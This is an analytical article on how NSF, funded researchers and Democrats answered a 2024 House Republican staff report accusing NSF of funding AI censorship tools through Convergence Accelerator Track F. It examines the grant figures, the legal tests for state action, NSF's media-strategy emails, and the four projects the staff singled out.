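# Responses to the House Weaponization Subcommittee's Report on the National Science Foundation

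## What the report charged and who answered

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the United States government's main funder of basic research outside medicine. In February 2024, Republican staff in the House of Representatives accused NSF of paying for artificial intelligence (AI) tools to censor online speech, and of hiding that it had done so. They worked for the Judiciary Committee and for a panel under it, the Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government, and they made the accusation in an interim report, "The Weaponization of the National Science Foundation" (hereafter the staff report). NSF, some of the researchers it had funded, other defenders of misinformation research, and Democrats in Congress rejected the report, some in a sentence and others at length.

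The House of Representatives created the Select Subcommittee in January 2023, soon after Republicans won control of the chamber, and authorized it to investigate violations of citizens' civil liberties. Jim Jordan, an Ohio Republican, chaired both the subcommittee and its parent committee. Stacey Plaskett, the delegate for the US Virgin Islands, was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. The subcommittee was already pursuing a broader allegation that federal agencies had pressured social media companies to suppress speech about COVID-19 and other subjects. Critics of those agencies speak of a "censorship-industrial complex", and the Epoch Times article *How the Government Used ‘Track F’ to Fund Censorship Tools* (2024) presented the NSF findings as part of it.

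Platforms moderate content when they remove, label or limit the reach of posts under their own rules. Fact-checkers, who mostly work for news organisations and non-profits, test public claims against the evidence and publish what they find. Misinformation researchers study how false claims spread, who believes them and what helps people resist them. Their results inform weather warnings, health advisories and product recalls, according to *I oversaw rigorous review of NSF-funded research on misinformation*, a defence of the field in Don Moynihan's newsletter.

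### Track F and its money

The grants at issue came from the Convergence Accelerator, a programme that NSF began in 2019 to turn research into usable tools. Its two topics for 2021 were the ocean economy (Track E) and "Trust and Authenticity in Communication Systems" (Track F). NSF (2021) posted the call for proposals on 18 March. For Track F, NSF wanted tools, techniques and teaching materials that would support public trust in information about health, climate, the news and other matters, and it listed hackers and misinformation among the threats. Phase 1 teams had nine months to turn an idea into a proof of concept. Only those teams could apply for Phase 2, which paid for building the product.

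The sum is short:

- Phase 1: 12 teams × $750,000 = $9 million
- Phase 2: 6 teams × $5 million = $30 million
- Track F in total: $39 million

Two other figures are easy to confuse with these. The first is the $21 million that NSF announced for its 2021 winners, which covered 28 teams at $750,000 each, 16 of them working on oceans. The second is $38.8 million, which appears in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Emails Show How Biden Officials Considered Covering Up Censorship Activities* and comes from a campaign group, the Foundation for Freedom Online. It is the group's tally of NSF spending on misinformation research, across programmes, from President Biden's inauguration to November 2022. It is within $200,000 of the Track F total by coincidence. The same article also mentions a grant that NSF made to Syracuse University in July 2019, two years before any Track F team received money.

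The staff singled out four of the twelve teams. Between them these four received $13 million, a third of the total.

| Team | Tool | What it was for | NSF money |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | WiseDex | Combines crowd judgments with AI to flag posts that break a platform's misinformation rules | $750,000 |
| Meedan, a non-profit software developer | Co-Insights | Lets people in Asian-American and Pacific Islander communities forward doubtful content to a tipline and find fact-checks | $5.75 million |
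| University of Wisconsin–Madison | CourseCorrect | Helps reporters, health bodies and election officials to address false claims | $5.75 million |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | Search Lit | Teaches people to judge what they find online | $750,000 |

Michigan and MIT did not advance past Phase 1. WiseDex, the tool of the four most plainly built to help platforms act against posts, received less than 2 per cent of the Track F money. The other eight teams shared the remaining $26 million. Their subjects included the state of local journalism (Temple University), online harassment (George Washington University) and financial misinformation aimed at minority communities (University of California, Irvine).

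### The five charges

The staff's case comes down to five claims, and each leans on a different sort of evidence.

1. The purpose of the projects was censorship. The staff described the tools as ones that governments and large technology companies could use to restrict some viewpoints and promote others. They relied on what the teams had written to win money and partners: grant proposals, pitch slides and promotional copy.
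2. The researchers and NSF knew that it was censorship. Here the staff quoted private remarks in which researchers conceded that work against misinformation is inherently political. Some of these people belonged to Track F and others to "similar projects", as The College Fix's *NSF paid universities to develop AI censorship tools for social media* noted, so an admission in the staff report need not come from anyone whom Track F paid.
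3. The researchers were partisan and condescending. The staff drew on proposals, emails and academic work that described certain groups as easily misled, among them conservatives, rural Americans, older adults and military families.
4. NSF hid the programme from the press and the public. The evidence is mainly internal: emails from Michael Pozmantier, the NSF official in charge of Track F, together with a draft media strategy and notes from two planning sessions, which the staff reprinted in an appendix.
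5. NSF obstructed Congress. For this the staff used their own correspondence with the agency and a count of the pages it had handed over.

The first charge needs a further legal step because the First Amendment restrains the government, and a private platform that deletes a post under its own rules does not breach it. In the letter serving the House Judiciary Committee's (2024) subpoena on NSF, Jordan cited *Norwood v. Harrison*, a 1973 Supreme Court decision, for the rule that a state may not induce private persons to do what the constitution forbids the state to do. On that theory, a research grant could amount to censorship if the government used it to get others to take posts down. The boundary was in dispute at the time. The Supreme Court was due to hear *Murthy v. Missouri*, a case on whether officials' contacts with technology companies had become coercive, on 18 March 2024.

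Much of the first charge also concerns the future. The staff wrote that the projects "threaten to help create a censorship regime" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024) and argued that AI could monitor speech on a scale no team of humans could match. Several of the tools were still in development at the time. The staff shifted between warning about what the tools could do and alleging that somebody had already used them to silence people, two claims that call for different replies.

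The subcommittee's majority staff, who work for the party in control, wrote the report and chose which documents to print. Their selection is no reason to think the documents false, but it makes the sentences around each quotation important, especially for the second and third charges, which depend on tone and on what a writer meant. Press coverage was also selective, and it left the source of at least one quotation unclear. The staff emphasized a remark that "broad swaths" of the public cannot tell truth from fiction online. The Daily Caller News Foundation traced it to the summary of MIT's project proposal, while the Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024) traced it to a 2018 academic study. The difference matters because a proposal is direct evidence of what NSF agreed to fund, and a paper published three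 years before the grant is much weaker evidence.

### From the first request to the subpoena

The dispute over documents ran for nine months before the public heard the charges. Most of the dates come from Jordan's subpoena letter.

- 19 February 2023: the Daily Caller News Foundation publishes an article by Katelynn Richardson on NSF's misinformation grants.
- 1 May 2023: Jordan asks NSF for its internal communications, and for its communications with companies and outside groups, about content moderation. The request covers Track F.
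- 13 June 2023: NSF answers with a letter and no documents.
- 25 August 2023: after a call in which committee staff named their priorities, NSF produces four documents, 13 pages in all.
- 15 December 2023: NSF produces 116 pages.
- 5 February 2024: having learned that a subpoena is under consideration, NSF produces 27 documents, 165 pages in all. The staff report bears this date.
- 6 February 2024: the committee releases the staff report, the Select Subcommittee holds a hearing on it, and Jordan issues the subpoena. NSF gives its first replies to the press.
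- 7 February 2024: three Democrats on the House Science Committee issue a joint statement.
- March 2024: The College Fix publishes replies from two of the researchers.

The three productions total 294 pages, which fits the "roughly 300" in the press reports. Jordan objected mainly to their contents. By his account, the August documents had nothing to do with Track F, and much of the February material was already public. He wrote that none of the pages included communications between NSF and the Track F teams.

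If that last complaint is accurate and NSF handed over no correspondence with its grantees, the committee must have obtained the emails to grantees that its staff printed from another source, most likely the grantees themselves. The committee did seek documents from them. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor on the CourseCorrect project, received a letter from Jordan in August, probably 2023, asking for documents, and a subpoena for them in September, according to Inside Higher Ed's *Misinformation research plows ahead—but so do detractors*. In the August letter, Jordan likened the NSF programme to other agencies' use of grants to "outsource censorship to third parties".

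The committee could show that relevant NSF emails existed and that NSF had not produced them. Jordan's letter cites one that NSF personnel sent to Track F grantees on 26 October 2021. This is the best-supported part of the fifth charge. The missing emails prove that NSF's production was incomplete, which is a fair grievance after nine months, but they do not show why. NSF may have decided to withhold them, or its search may have been slow or narrow. The committee had asked NSF only for voluntary cooperation before it published the accusation of stonewalling, and it issued its first compulsory demand to the agency hours later.

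The subpoena called for the same categories of communications as the May 2023 request. The staff already planned to use the evidence in considering legislation, which the two panels said could include a bar on NSF funding for AI tools of this kind.

### Who replied, and through which outlets

NSF's letter of June 2023 is part of the same exchange but predates the staff report. On 6 February 2024 an NSF spokesperson gave a statement to the Washington Examiner. The agency also replied to the Daily Caller News Foundation, which used its statements in the article on the emails and in *Jim Jordan Subpoenas National Science Foundation For Communications*. The Washington Times also asked NSF for comment but had received no reply when it published. An NSF spokesman later replied to The Epoch Times. All of these outlets lean to the right, and the Daily Caller News Foundation is the news service affiliated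 with The Daily Caller, a site that NSF was accused of shunning.

The College Fix, a conservative site that covers universities, emailed all four teams that the staff singled out. Wagner replied for Wisconsin, and Paul Resnick, who directed WiseDex at Michigan, referred the reporter to the project's website. The article includes no response from MIT or Meedan. The defence of misinformation research in Moynihan's newsletter came later and responded to the Trump administration's cancellation of NSF grants in the field rather than to the report.

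The Democrats responded through official channels. Plaskett spoke at the hearing of the House Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government. The witnesses included Richardson, the investigative journalist Lee Fang, and Greg Lukianoff, head of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group. The next day Zoe Lofgren, Valerie Foushee and Haley Stevens, all ranking members on the House Science Committee or its subcommittees, responded in a press statement, *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee Targeting* (2024).

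No response from the majority to any of these replies has turned up, either in coverage from February and March 2024 or in connection with the staff report on AI and speech that the committee issued that December. In his subpoena letter, Jordan disputes NSF's claim that it cooperated, but he signed the letter on the day the replies began, and it addresses only the fifth charge.

Richardson, a witness and not a member of the majority, came closest to answering on the first charge. In remarks included in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Video News Clips*, she acknowledged that NSF denies engaging in censorship or partnering directly with platforms, then turned to the projects it had funded with taxpayers' money. She objected to what NSF funded, which a denial about the agency's own conduct does not address.

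## NSF's answer on censorship and concealment

NSF met the first charge with a flat denial. Its spokesman told The Epoch Times, in the statement printed in *How the Government Used ‘Track F’ to Fund Censorship Tools*, that the agency "does not engage in censorship" and "has no role in content policies or regulations". Whether that is true depends on what censorship means, and people in this dispute used the word for at least four things:

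- The state suppresses speech itself, through a law, a prosecution or an order.
- Officials press a platform to take posts down, with a threat either stated or implied.
- A platform removes or buries posts under its own rules.
- The state pays for tools that a platform, a newsroom or an agency might later use on other people's posts.

The staff described NSF's payments for tools as censorship because of how others might use them. Their charge did not depend on NSF banning speech or pressuring a platform. NSF denied suppressing speech or writing anyone's rules. It did not deny the payments, which are listed in its public award database.

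Republicans sometimes used the word "censorship" for the opposite of silencing. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Demands Answers on Taxpayer-Funded Censorship*, a press release from October 2023, described more than 105 grants, worth over $66 million, as funding for censorship. One of its examples is $120,008 to Georgia Tech for a program that drafts replies to misinformation, which add speech and leave the original post in place. Another is $5 million for a support service for journalists who face harassment online.

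### Five terms that NSF did not define

The press release followed a hearing on 4 October 2023, four months before the staff report. Sethuraman Panchanathan, then NSF's director, testified, and Ted Cruz of Texas, the Senate Commerce Committee's ranking Republican, pressed him on the misinformation grants. Panchanathan went further than the spokesman later would: "We do not regulate any content and engage with anybody who also does so." The second half is very hard to defend if read literally, because platforms regulate content constantly and NSF had paid the WiseDex team to develop a product for them.

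Cruz (2023) followed up in writing with *Ranking Member Cruz Questions for the Record for National Science Foundation Director*, which asked Panchanathan to define five expressions from the testimony: "censorship", "regulate content", "controlling content", "engage" and "in the business of". The Senate Commerce Committee's official hearing record, *CHIPS and Science Implementation and Oversight* (2025), includes NSF's one-paragraph reply, which defines none of them. NSF wrote instead that it enables scientists to study how information flows through computer networks and how users behave on them.

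This changed the subject, and was probably a mistake even from NSF's point of view. If NSF had defined censorship as government action to remove or punish lawful speech, most of what Panchanathan said would have been defensible, and Cruz would have had to argue that a research grant can meet the definition. Cruz did argue this two months later, in a letter of 5 December that compared the grants to hiring a "hitman to kill speech" and asked whether NSF still maintained that it did not engage with anybody who restricts lawful speech (Cruz, 2023).

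That letter's example is weaker than the metaphor. Cruz wrote that NSF had given two universities money for the Election Integrity Partnership, a group that tracked election rumours and reported some of them to platforms. But the press release he cited as evidence of the funding is from August 2021, nine months after the 2020 election that made the partnership famous.

By February 2024, NSF's statements no longer included the claim about not engaging with anybody. The spokesman said only that NSF had no role in content policies, and the assurance Richardson recounted at the House hearing covered only direct partnerships with platforms. Both statements are easier to defend than what Panchanathan told the Senate.

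### Did Congress ask for Track F?

In addition to its denial, NSF maintained that Congress had asked for the research and that it had chosen the projects through merit review, in which outside experts assess proposals. If all of this is true, NSF was carrying out a lawful instruction through a neutral procedure, and the complaint should be directed at Congress.

In its June 2023 letter to Jordan, which the staff reprinted as an appendix, NSF cited three directives from Congress. Only one came before Track F opened for proposals in March 2021: the Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks (IOGAN) Act, which became law on 23 December 2020. The act, named after the technique behind early deepfakes, directed NSF to support research on manipulated and synthetic media, including research on how well the public can recognize them.

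One of the late directives is a passage on foreign influence in the explanatory statement to the 2022 budget, which Congress passed in March 2022, a year after the call for proposals. NSF had a better case than its letter made. It told the Senate Commerce Committee that the same passage was in the statement to the 2021 budget, from December 2020. The passage "encouraged" NSF to consider more research that would help counter foreign adversaries' attempts to sway Americans online. It was not an order, and explanatory statements are guidance rather than law, but it came before Track F.

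Congress had asked for work in this area by the time NSF invited proposals, but it is less clear that Track F exists because Congress asked. After Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, attacked one of the projects in December 2022, the National Science Foundation's *Response to Senator Ernst's December 2022 "Make 'em Squeal" Report* traced the topic to the Convergence Accelerator's own process for gathering ideas and to an NSF-funded workshop on inauthentic behaviour online. It does not mention any instruction from Congress. The workshop report dates from November 2020, a month before either of the early directives. The IOGAN bill had been before Congress since 2019, so the people who planned the workshop may well have known what was coming. Still, an NSF spokesman was simplifying the history when he said in April 2025 that Congress had made its requests and the Accelerator had then "initiated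 Track F", as quoted in The Federalist's *After Trump's Election, Several NSF-Funded Censorship Tools Go Missing* (2025).

The subject matter is a bigger difficulty than the dates. The IOGAN Act is about fabricated media and the budget passage is about foreign adversaries. In its statement to The Epoch Times, NSF likewise spoke of deepfakes, adversaries and scammers. Much of Track F dealt with ordinary Americans saying things that the researchers considered false. NSF's answers to Cruz show how far it had to reach to connect the two:

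| Phase 2 award | Purpose, according to NSF | How NSF tied it to foreign influence |
|---|---|---|
| University of Wisconsin | Point out emerging narratives based on unverified information to journalists, who decide whether to cover them | Journalists can inform the public about foreign operations |
| University of Washington | Design digital literacy training with Black and rural communities and community colleges | A better-informed public will understand such operations |
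| George Washington University | Support journalists and experts who face harassment | These people can help counter such operations and may come under attack for it |

None of these links is absurd, since foreign campaigns often amplify domestic rumours and a tool cannot easily separate the two. But with links this loose, the directive could cover almost any research on public debate, and NSF did not state a limit. For all three awards, NSF also cited a clause of the IOGAN Act on public understanding of manipulated media. It called the clause section 4(4) in these answers but had quoted it from section 3 in the June letter.

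### What merit review can show

Merit review is the best established of the three premises but the least relevant. NSF told Ernst that it funds about one proposal in five and that reviewers judge each on its intellectual merit and broader impacts. That is decent evidence against the idea that officials gave money to friends to silence opponents. However, NSF chose the topic before any reviewer saw a proposal, and a reviewer could rate a moderation system highly on both criteria without considering how it would affect lawful speech.

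Cruz's written questions listed nineteen awards, four-fifths of them outside Track F. For each, he demanded a "yes" or "no" on whether it was consistent with the First Amendment, along with any analysis NSF had done. NSF described every award but gave one general answer on the law and supplied no analysis of any individual award. It said that it does not endorse its grantees' findings and that its grant rules attach a disclaimer to their final public reports, so the funding "does not abridge" freedom of speech. The disclaimer establishes that a researcher's opinions are not the government's, but it does not address Cruz's concern about how the tools would affect the speech of third parties.

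NSF's description of a Boston University award repeats word for word its description of a University of Florida project on a different subject, which suggests haste.

The most awkward item on the list was the $16,014 that went to the University of Oklahoma. The project's software was meant to help public agencies send out correct information in a crisis, with an option to notify social media companies of misinformation. That option comes closer to officials pressing platforms than most of what NSF funded. NSF replied that the money paid for a course in entrepreneurship and supported no technical research. This reply addressed the allegation specifically, although NSF also defended the software as the sort of thing Congress wanted.

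### When funding becomes censorship in law

When a platform's moderators remove a user's post, the user has a constitutional claim only if the government is responsible for the decision. Under the usual test, which the Supreme Court set in *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the state must have coerced the private party or encouraged it so strongly that the choice is in effect the state's own. Government funding alone does not normally meet this test. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn*, decided the same day, the Court held that a private school had not acted for the state when it dismissed staff who had spoken out against its policies, even though nearly all its income came from public funds.

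The law is stricter about pressure. *NRA v. Vullo*, from May 2024, confirmed that officials may not use threats to make private companies punish speech the officials dislike. FIRE, the free speech group that Greg Lukianoff heads, likewise asks whether officials threatened punishment, and it counts indirect threats as well as formal ones.

Jordan's best authority for the opposite view is *Norwood v. Harrison*, in which the Supreme Court struck down Mississippi's program of lending textbooks to pupils at private schools that excluded Black children. The Court did not find that the state had coerced anyone; it was enough that the aid helped the schools discriminate. If the same reasoning applied to speech, a grant for moderation software might be vulnerable. But *Norwood* arose from the states' duty to end segregation in schools, and a court would have to extend it considerably to cover a university's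 prototype.

A plaintiff would also have to show that someone finished the tool, a platform adopted it, the tool flagged the plaintiff's lawful post, and the platform removed the post for that reason, before a court would consider whether the government was responsible. Michigan's tool never got past Phase 1. On the evidence the staff published, NSF's denial of censorship is therefore sound as a matter of constitutional law, though it does not answer Richardson's objection to the spending.

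On 26 June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Murthy v. Missouri* that the plaintiffs lacked standing, because they had not shown that officials, rather than platforms acting on their own judgment, had caused their losses. The majority expressly did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment, so it left open where persuasion ends and coercion begins. Even a full ruling on such contacts with platforms would have applied to research grants only by analogy. The reasoning on causation would still make a suit over Track F harder to win, since a grant is several steps further from a deleted post than an official's email to Facebook.

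The case returned to the trial court and ended in a settlement dated 23 March 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* contains the terms. Judge Terry Doughty signed it, according to MTSU's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. For ten years, the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency may not threaten five named platforms with punishment to make them remove protected speech, and may not direct or veto the platforms' moderation decisions. The ban protects only the plaintiffs' own posts, and the agencies may still give companies information to use as they wish. The parties admitted nothing, and the ban does not apply to NSF.

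The Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* celebrated the decree as the end of an assault on free speech. Techdirt's *The Missouri v. Biden ‘Settlement’ Is A Fake Victory* objected that the decree permits just what the Biden administration had been doing. It also claimed that the Supreme Court had found no coercion, which goes too far because the Court ruled only on standing. In May 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced a settlement in a related suit, *Berenson v. Biden*. When these settlements were reached, neither case had produced a Supreme Court ruling on the merits, let alone one on grants.

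### The media strategy and the emails

NSF made two statements about concealment that are hard to reconcile. It told the Daily Caller News Foundation that it "did not at any point attempt to conceal" Track F from the public, Congress or the media. It also said that the Track F media strategy, a November 2021 draft, went against official policy, that NSF's leaders had not contributed to it or known about it, and that NSF was not using it.

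NSF's answer is consistent with the documents the subcommittee staff published only if "NSF" means the agency's leadership. Michael Pozmantier ran Track F and represented NSF to the funded teams. The agency can fairly say that a manager's draft is not agency policy, and nothing the staff published shows that NSF Director Sethuraman Panchanathan had seen it. But NSF's February 2024 statement that the strategy "is not being used" leaves open whether anyone used it in the previous two years.

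The emails and notes vary widely in what they prove. The draft strategy included a list of media outlets to avoid. Paul Resnick of WiseDex objected, and the people working on the draft agreed to remove the list. This shows that somebody at or around NSF thought a blacklist was acceptable, and that a grantee's objection was enough to stop it. The episode is weak evidence that NSF actually shut out conservative outlets.

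The advice on hostile reporters is more serious. According to *How the Government Used ‘Track F’ to Fund Censorship Tools*, NSF officials ignored requests from outlets that they thought were only interested in "attacking" their programmes, and required the teams to send press releases to the government before publishing them. Many funders ask to see press releases in advance. Choosing which reporters to answer by their likely attitude is harder to reconcile with the agency's claim, made in the same statement as its denial, that it prioritizes openness to "the entire American public".

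NSF issued a press release in 2021 announcing the Phase 1 winners and the sums involved, but put out no equivalent in 2022 for the much larger Phase 2 awards. In its denial, NSF does not explain why.

The most damaging email is from 20 February 2023, the day after the Daily Caller News Foundation reported on Track F and linked to videos about it. In it, Pozmantier wrote of "pulling them down or locking the page ASAP". This shows an intention to hide public material because a journalist had found it, and NSF's statement does not address it. The email does not establish that anyone removed the videos or locked the page. The Federalist was still citing online videos from two of the projects in April 2025, though these may not be the same videos.

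At the House hearing, Richardson asked why NSF should fund tools that tell reporters what is true if it reacted to fair questions by looking for ways to rebrand. The Daily Caller News Foundation published her remarks. Hers is a good argument about whether to trust NSF, but it does not show that the tools are censorship. An agency can be evasive about a lawful programme simply because it fears the coverage.

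### What was public, and what Congress got

Track F was always public. NSF published the call for proposals, the 2021 winners and an entry in its award database for each grant. The footnotes to Cruz's questions cite USAspending.gov, the government's public spending record, for every award on his list. In its reply to Ernst, NSF named Track F, explained how the two phases worked and linked to a document on the second phase, filed on its website under October 2022. The missing press release is therefore somewhat weaker evidence of concealment, since NSF had put some Phase 2 material online within weeks of the awards.

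The reply to Ernst also shows that NSF could be precise when it chose to. The project was the Analysis and Response Toolkit for Trust, a guide for people who want to respond to doubtful claims in online conversations. When Ernst attacked it, she tied it to a separate news-rating scheme run by the same organization, Hacks/Hackers. NSF answered that the rating scheme had done one task for the project, for less than 1 per cent of the Phase 1 money, and had received nothing from Phase 2. NSF was less convincing when it said that the toolkit did not "intend to persuade citizens", since the project's title refers to resources "to Address Vaccine Hesitancy".

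NSF did not hide the existence, cost or subject of Track F. But the charge of concealment is right, at least about the officials in charge of the programme, in that they tried to keep unfriendly reporters away and considered withdrawing material that was already public.

NSF gave Jordan's committee a much less detailed response than it gave Ernst or Cruz. When the committee complained about the 294 pages NSF had produced, NSF said publicly that it had been working with the committee and would continue to do so. It did not dispute the count or explain why its emails to the Track F teams were missing. NSF could have answered this charge with facts more easily than the others, because only NSF knew how it had searched its files and what it had withheld.

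NSF's later statements were not always reliable either. On 2 April 2025 The Federalist quoted the spokesman as saying that the programme "has not made an award since 2021", but the same article lists several $5 million awards from 2022. He may have been counting Phase 2 as a continuation of the 2021 awards, but a reader would not guess that. When asked how much each project had received in total, he pointed to the award database.

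### The reversal of April 2025

In that statement, the spokesman still defended Track F as something Congress had wanted and said that NSF played no role in content policies. Sixteen days later, on 18 April 2025, NSF announced that it would no longer support research aimed at combating misinformation and began terminating existing grants, including those on misinformation and many on diversity. Panchanathan resigned on 24 April.

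The reason NSF gave in its statement on the new priorities was that such research "could be used to infringe on the constitutionally protected speech rights of American citizens". Much of this wording comes from the executive order on censorship that President Trump signed on 20 January 2025. In the order, Trump asserted that the previous administration had infringed those rights, while NSF claimed only a risk that the research could be used to infringe them.

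NSF did not concede the staff report's factual claims. It named no Track F project that had suppressed anyone's speech, withdrew none of its earlier denials, and did not address the media strategy or the emails. It did, however, accept the staff's view that a tool's possible use against lawful speech is reason enough not to fund it. NSF had declined to discuss that view when Cruz raised it in 2023, but adopted it in 2025 under a new president, without publishing any new evidence about the grants.

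## The researchers' answers checked against the project documents

NSF responded on behalf of the whole programme, but the four teams that the staff singled out were building very different tools, so a defence that works for one can fail for another.

### WiseDex and the Michigan slide

The staff alleged that Michigan wanted to help large platforms decide what to remove or otherwise censor. Paul Resnick replied to The College Fix by pointing to the project's website, where the team had put most of its design. The archived WiseDex site offers a public summary and the full Phase 2 proposal, slightly edited from the version sent to NSF, under the headline "Enabling fast, comprehensive misinformation enforcement". In effect, Resnick accepted the staff's account of what the tool was for and left readers to decide whether to call it "censorship".

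Resnick and Berinsky, in *NSF Convergence Accelerator Track F*, the Phase 2 proposal, described the problem as one of missed posts. They cited a sample in which Facebook had failed to label 29 per cent of the misinformation in English and 70 per cent of it in Spanish. Platforms write their rules in general terms, and reviewers struggle to apply them to a particular post. WiseDex was to turn the rules into a database of specific claims, in four stages:

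1. Paid workers collect material from published fact-checks, from users' tips and from their own searches.
2. Other workers, helped by software that groups similar posts, reduce the material to a single claim, such as that COVID vaccines suppress people's immune response.
3. An expert assembles a "casebook" of arguments and evidence about the claim. A jury of laypeople then decides whether the claim is misleading and how much harm it would do.
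4. More workers, again with AI, produce search terms in several languages, along with example posts that do and do not match the claim.

A platform would run the search terms over its own posts and send the results to its human reviewers. The team required only a tenth of the posts a term found to contain the claim, so the design would not have worked without the reviewers. A platform could ignore any criteria that were not in its own rules, and it chose the penalty, which might be a warning label, a lower ranking or removal. The team also planned a service that would automatically match posts to claims and return a confidence score. The team intended the scores to guide human review, although a platform could presumably have acted on them directly.

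So the platforms would have made the decisions under their own rules, as the website implies. But in its public summary, *Enabling Fast, Comprehensive Misinformation Enforcement*, the WiseDex team welcomed inquiries from government agencies that could suggest claims for the database. And in a pilot of the third stage, an epidemiologist used a page from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as evidence on the vaccine claim. An agency could therefore have proposed a claim and also supplied the evidence against it. A jury would still have had to agree, and the team named universities, a non-profit and a company as partners, but no federal agency. Even so, this is the closest that any of the four projects came to being the tool for governments that the staff described.

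The team also planned to publish report cards on the platforms. It would sample public posts, check them again later, and calculate what share of those that broke the platform's own policy had been labeled within an hour, a day or three days. The staff complained in their report that researchers use bad publicity to push reluctant companies into removing posts, and the report cards would have been a mild form of this. All the example measures that Resnick and Berinsky gave count posts that a platform missed and leave out posts that it removed by mistake, so a platform that wanted a better grade would have had reason to remove more.

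The Michigan team has a better defence against the charge of partisanship than its director gave. For topics that divide Americans politically, the juries were to include both Republicans and Democrats. Jurors could send back a casebook they considered biased, and outsiders could appeal a judgment by submitting new evidence. The team also planned to survey Americans on how many wrongly flagged posts they would tolerate in exchange for catching more of the bad ones. CSMR, the Michigan social media centre that Resnick directs, had announced the Phase 1 project as an attempt to make judgments that people would accept as legitimate whatever their politics. However, Resnick and Berinsky began from the premise that there is "widespread agreement" that platforms should label, demote or remove misinformation, a view that House Republicans, a large group, clearly did not share.

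The most quoted line in the staff report comes from notes for a presentation to NSF, in which the Michigan team offered to relieve platforms of difficult judgments by "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship". Jordan described the slide as a pitch for the money, and The Federalist, citing the committee, called it the team's first pitch to NSF. But the team presented it a month after NSF had made the Phase 1 award, so it cannot have won Michigan its $750,000. "Pitch" is defensible as a loose description because the team still had Phase 2 money to compete for, though NSF turned down its Phase 2 proposal.

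The slide's wording is still awkward for Michigan. It most likely means that platforms already decide what to suppress and would welcome an outside jury to make the difficult decisions, an arrangement the proposal describes at length. But someone on the team thought "censorship" was a fair word for that work. Resnick could have explained the slide briefly, but the website he referred to does not mention it.

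### CourseCorrect and the advertisements

Michael Wagner gave the shortest reply, telling The College Fix that "our project censors exactly no one". He explained the method a year later in PBS Wisconsin's *Michael Wagner on Federal Research Grant Cuts at UW-Madison* (2025). The team looked for online networks of people sharing a claim that might be false, then checked whether at least three independent fact-checks or studies had found it untrue. If so, the team wrote a message with accurate information and paid the platform to show it as an advertisement to people who had seen the false claim, while the original post stayed up. The team wanted to learn whether this did any good.

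Wagner's denial is correct if censorship means removing or hiding speech. The method also predates the criticism. Judicial Watch, a conservative group hostile to the project, had described it as a way to correct false claims and test the corrections in real time.

But the staff had accused NSF of funding "censorship and propaganda tools", and Wagner answered only the charge of censorship. In the project's award abstract, the team said it wanted to address vaccine hesitancy during the pandemic and "widespread skepticism about American election integrity". By 2021, that skepticism was held mostly by one party's voters. The staff could fairly object that taxpayers were paying to change those voters' minds, with election officials among the intended users. Paying for persuasion is different from silencing people, and governments do it routinely in public health campaigns. Whether a government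 should also do it on the subject of elections is open to reasonable disagreement, and Wagner's "censors exactly no one" does not address that question.

The staff also printed an email in which Wagner stressed food safety. Compared with the abstract, this emphasis was selective but not necessarily false, because one of the project's professors had said that misinformation was not confined to elections and COVID, according to Judicial Watch. It resembles the advice in notes from NSF's media planning sessions, summarized by The College Fix, to call the work "non-ideological", give examples from both sides and use sports metaphors. People who follow such advice are not lying, but a reporter who heard only about food safety would have had a poor idea of why NSF had funded the project.

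The Wisconsin team had renamed the project Chime In by early 2024. When The Federalist asked about it in 2025, a university spokesman said it promoted good information on public health while "avoiding content moderation", but did not mention elections.

### Co-Insights and the tipline

Meedan answered late, in April 2025, when a representative told The Federalist that Meedan strongly supported free speech, that its tools "were opt-in and only provided additional information", and that the project had ended in 2024.

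This is accurate for the part of Co-Insights that the public would have used. A person who receives a doubtful message forwards it to a tipline, a number or account set up for the purpose. Software compares the message with published fact-checks and sends back any that match. Using the tipline is voluntary, and nothing happens to the message or its author.

"Opt-in" describes the rest of the project less well. The Federalist quoted a description of Co-Insights as a system to "scan millions of posts" for misinformation aimed at Asian-American and Pacific Islander communities, and the people who wrote those posts had not opted in. Reading public posts is ordinary social science and does not remove them, but Meedan's statement does not mention the scanning.

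Meedan would also have joined WiseDex as a partner in Phase 2. It ran tiplines for about two dozen fact-checking organisations around the world. Resnick and Berinsky wrote that Meedan would let those organisations, if they wished, share their data with WiseDex, where it would help workers find new claims for platforms to search for. A message that somebody had forwarded to get an answer could then have contributed to enforcement against other people's posts. The plan ended when NSF rejected the WiseDex proposal. Meedan's statement therefore describes Co-Insights fairly but omits part of what Meedan hoped to do under Track F.

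The staff emphasized an email that imagined a "dream world" for dealing with content that platforms had removed. The email is evidence of what its writer would have liked, but much weaker evidence of what Co-Insights did. Still, it concerns removal, which Meedan avoided in its phrase about "additional information", and Meedan did not explain the email.

### Search Lit and the charge of condescension

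Of the four projects, Search Lit had the least to do with moderation. It was a set of teaching materials and would not have flagged, ranked or answered anyone's posts. The staff used it mainly to support their third charge, that the researchers looked down on the people they studied. The staff wrote that the MIT team thought conservatives, minorities and veterans "uniquely incapable" of judging what they read online.

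The team's proposal, which the staff reprinted as Appendix D, does not support that sentence. The groups the MIT team named are not the three on the staff's list. The team described search skills as low across the whole population, which would not make any one group uniquely bad at searching. The remark about "broad swaths" of the public, whichever document it first came from, is also a general complaint. The team credited the conservative groups that researchers had studied with a good search habit, which would be odd if it considered them incapable.

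The main skill taught was lateral reading, which means leaving a web page to look on other pages for information about who is behind it. Professional fact-checkers work this way. The reader must still decide which of those other pages to trust, so a sceptic could object that the method leaves the original problem unsolved and that a teacher's politics may influence the decision. But the reader makes that decision, and can apply the method to a government website as easily as to a blog.

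The charge is partly right, because the team did pick out particular communities as needing help, and people in those communities may resent it. But designers of public education nearly always choose an audience, and they do not usually mean it as an insult. The College Fix wrote to the MIT team and printed no answer, so the best rebuttal to this part of the staff report is in the report's appendix.

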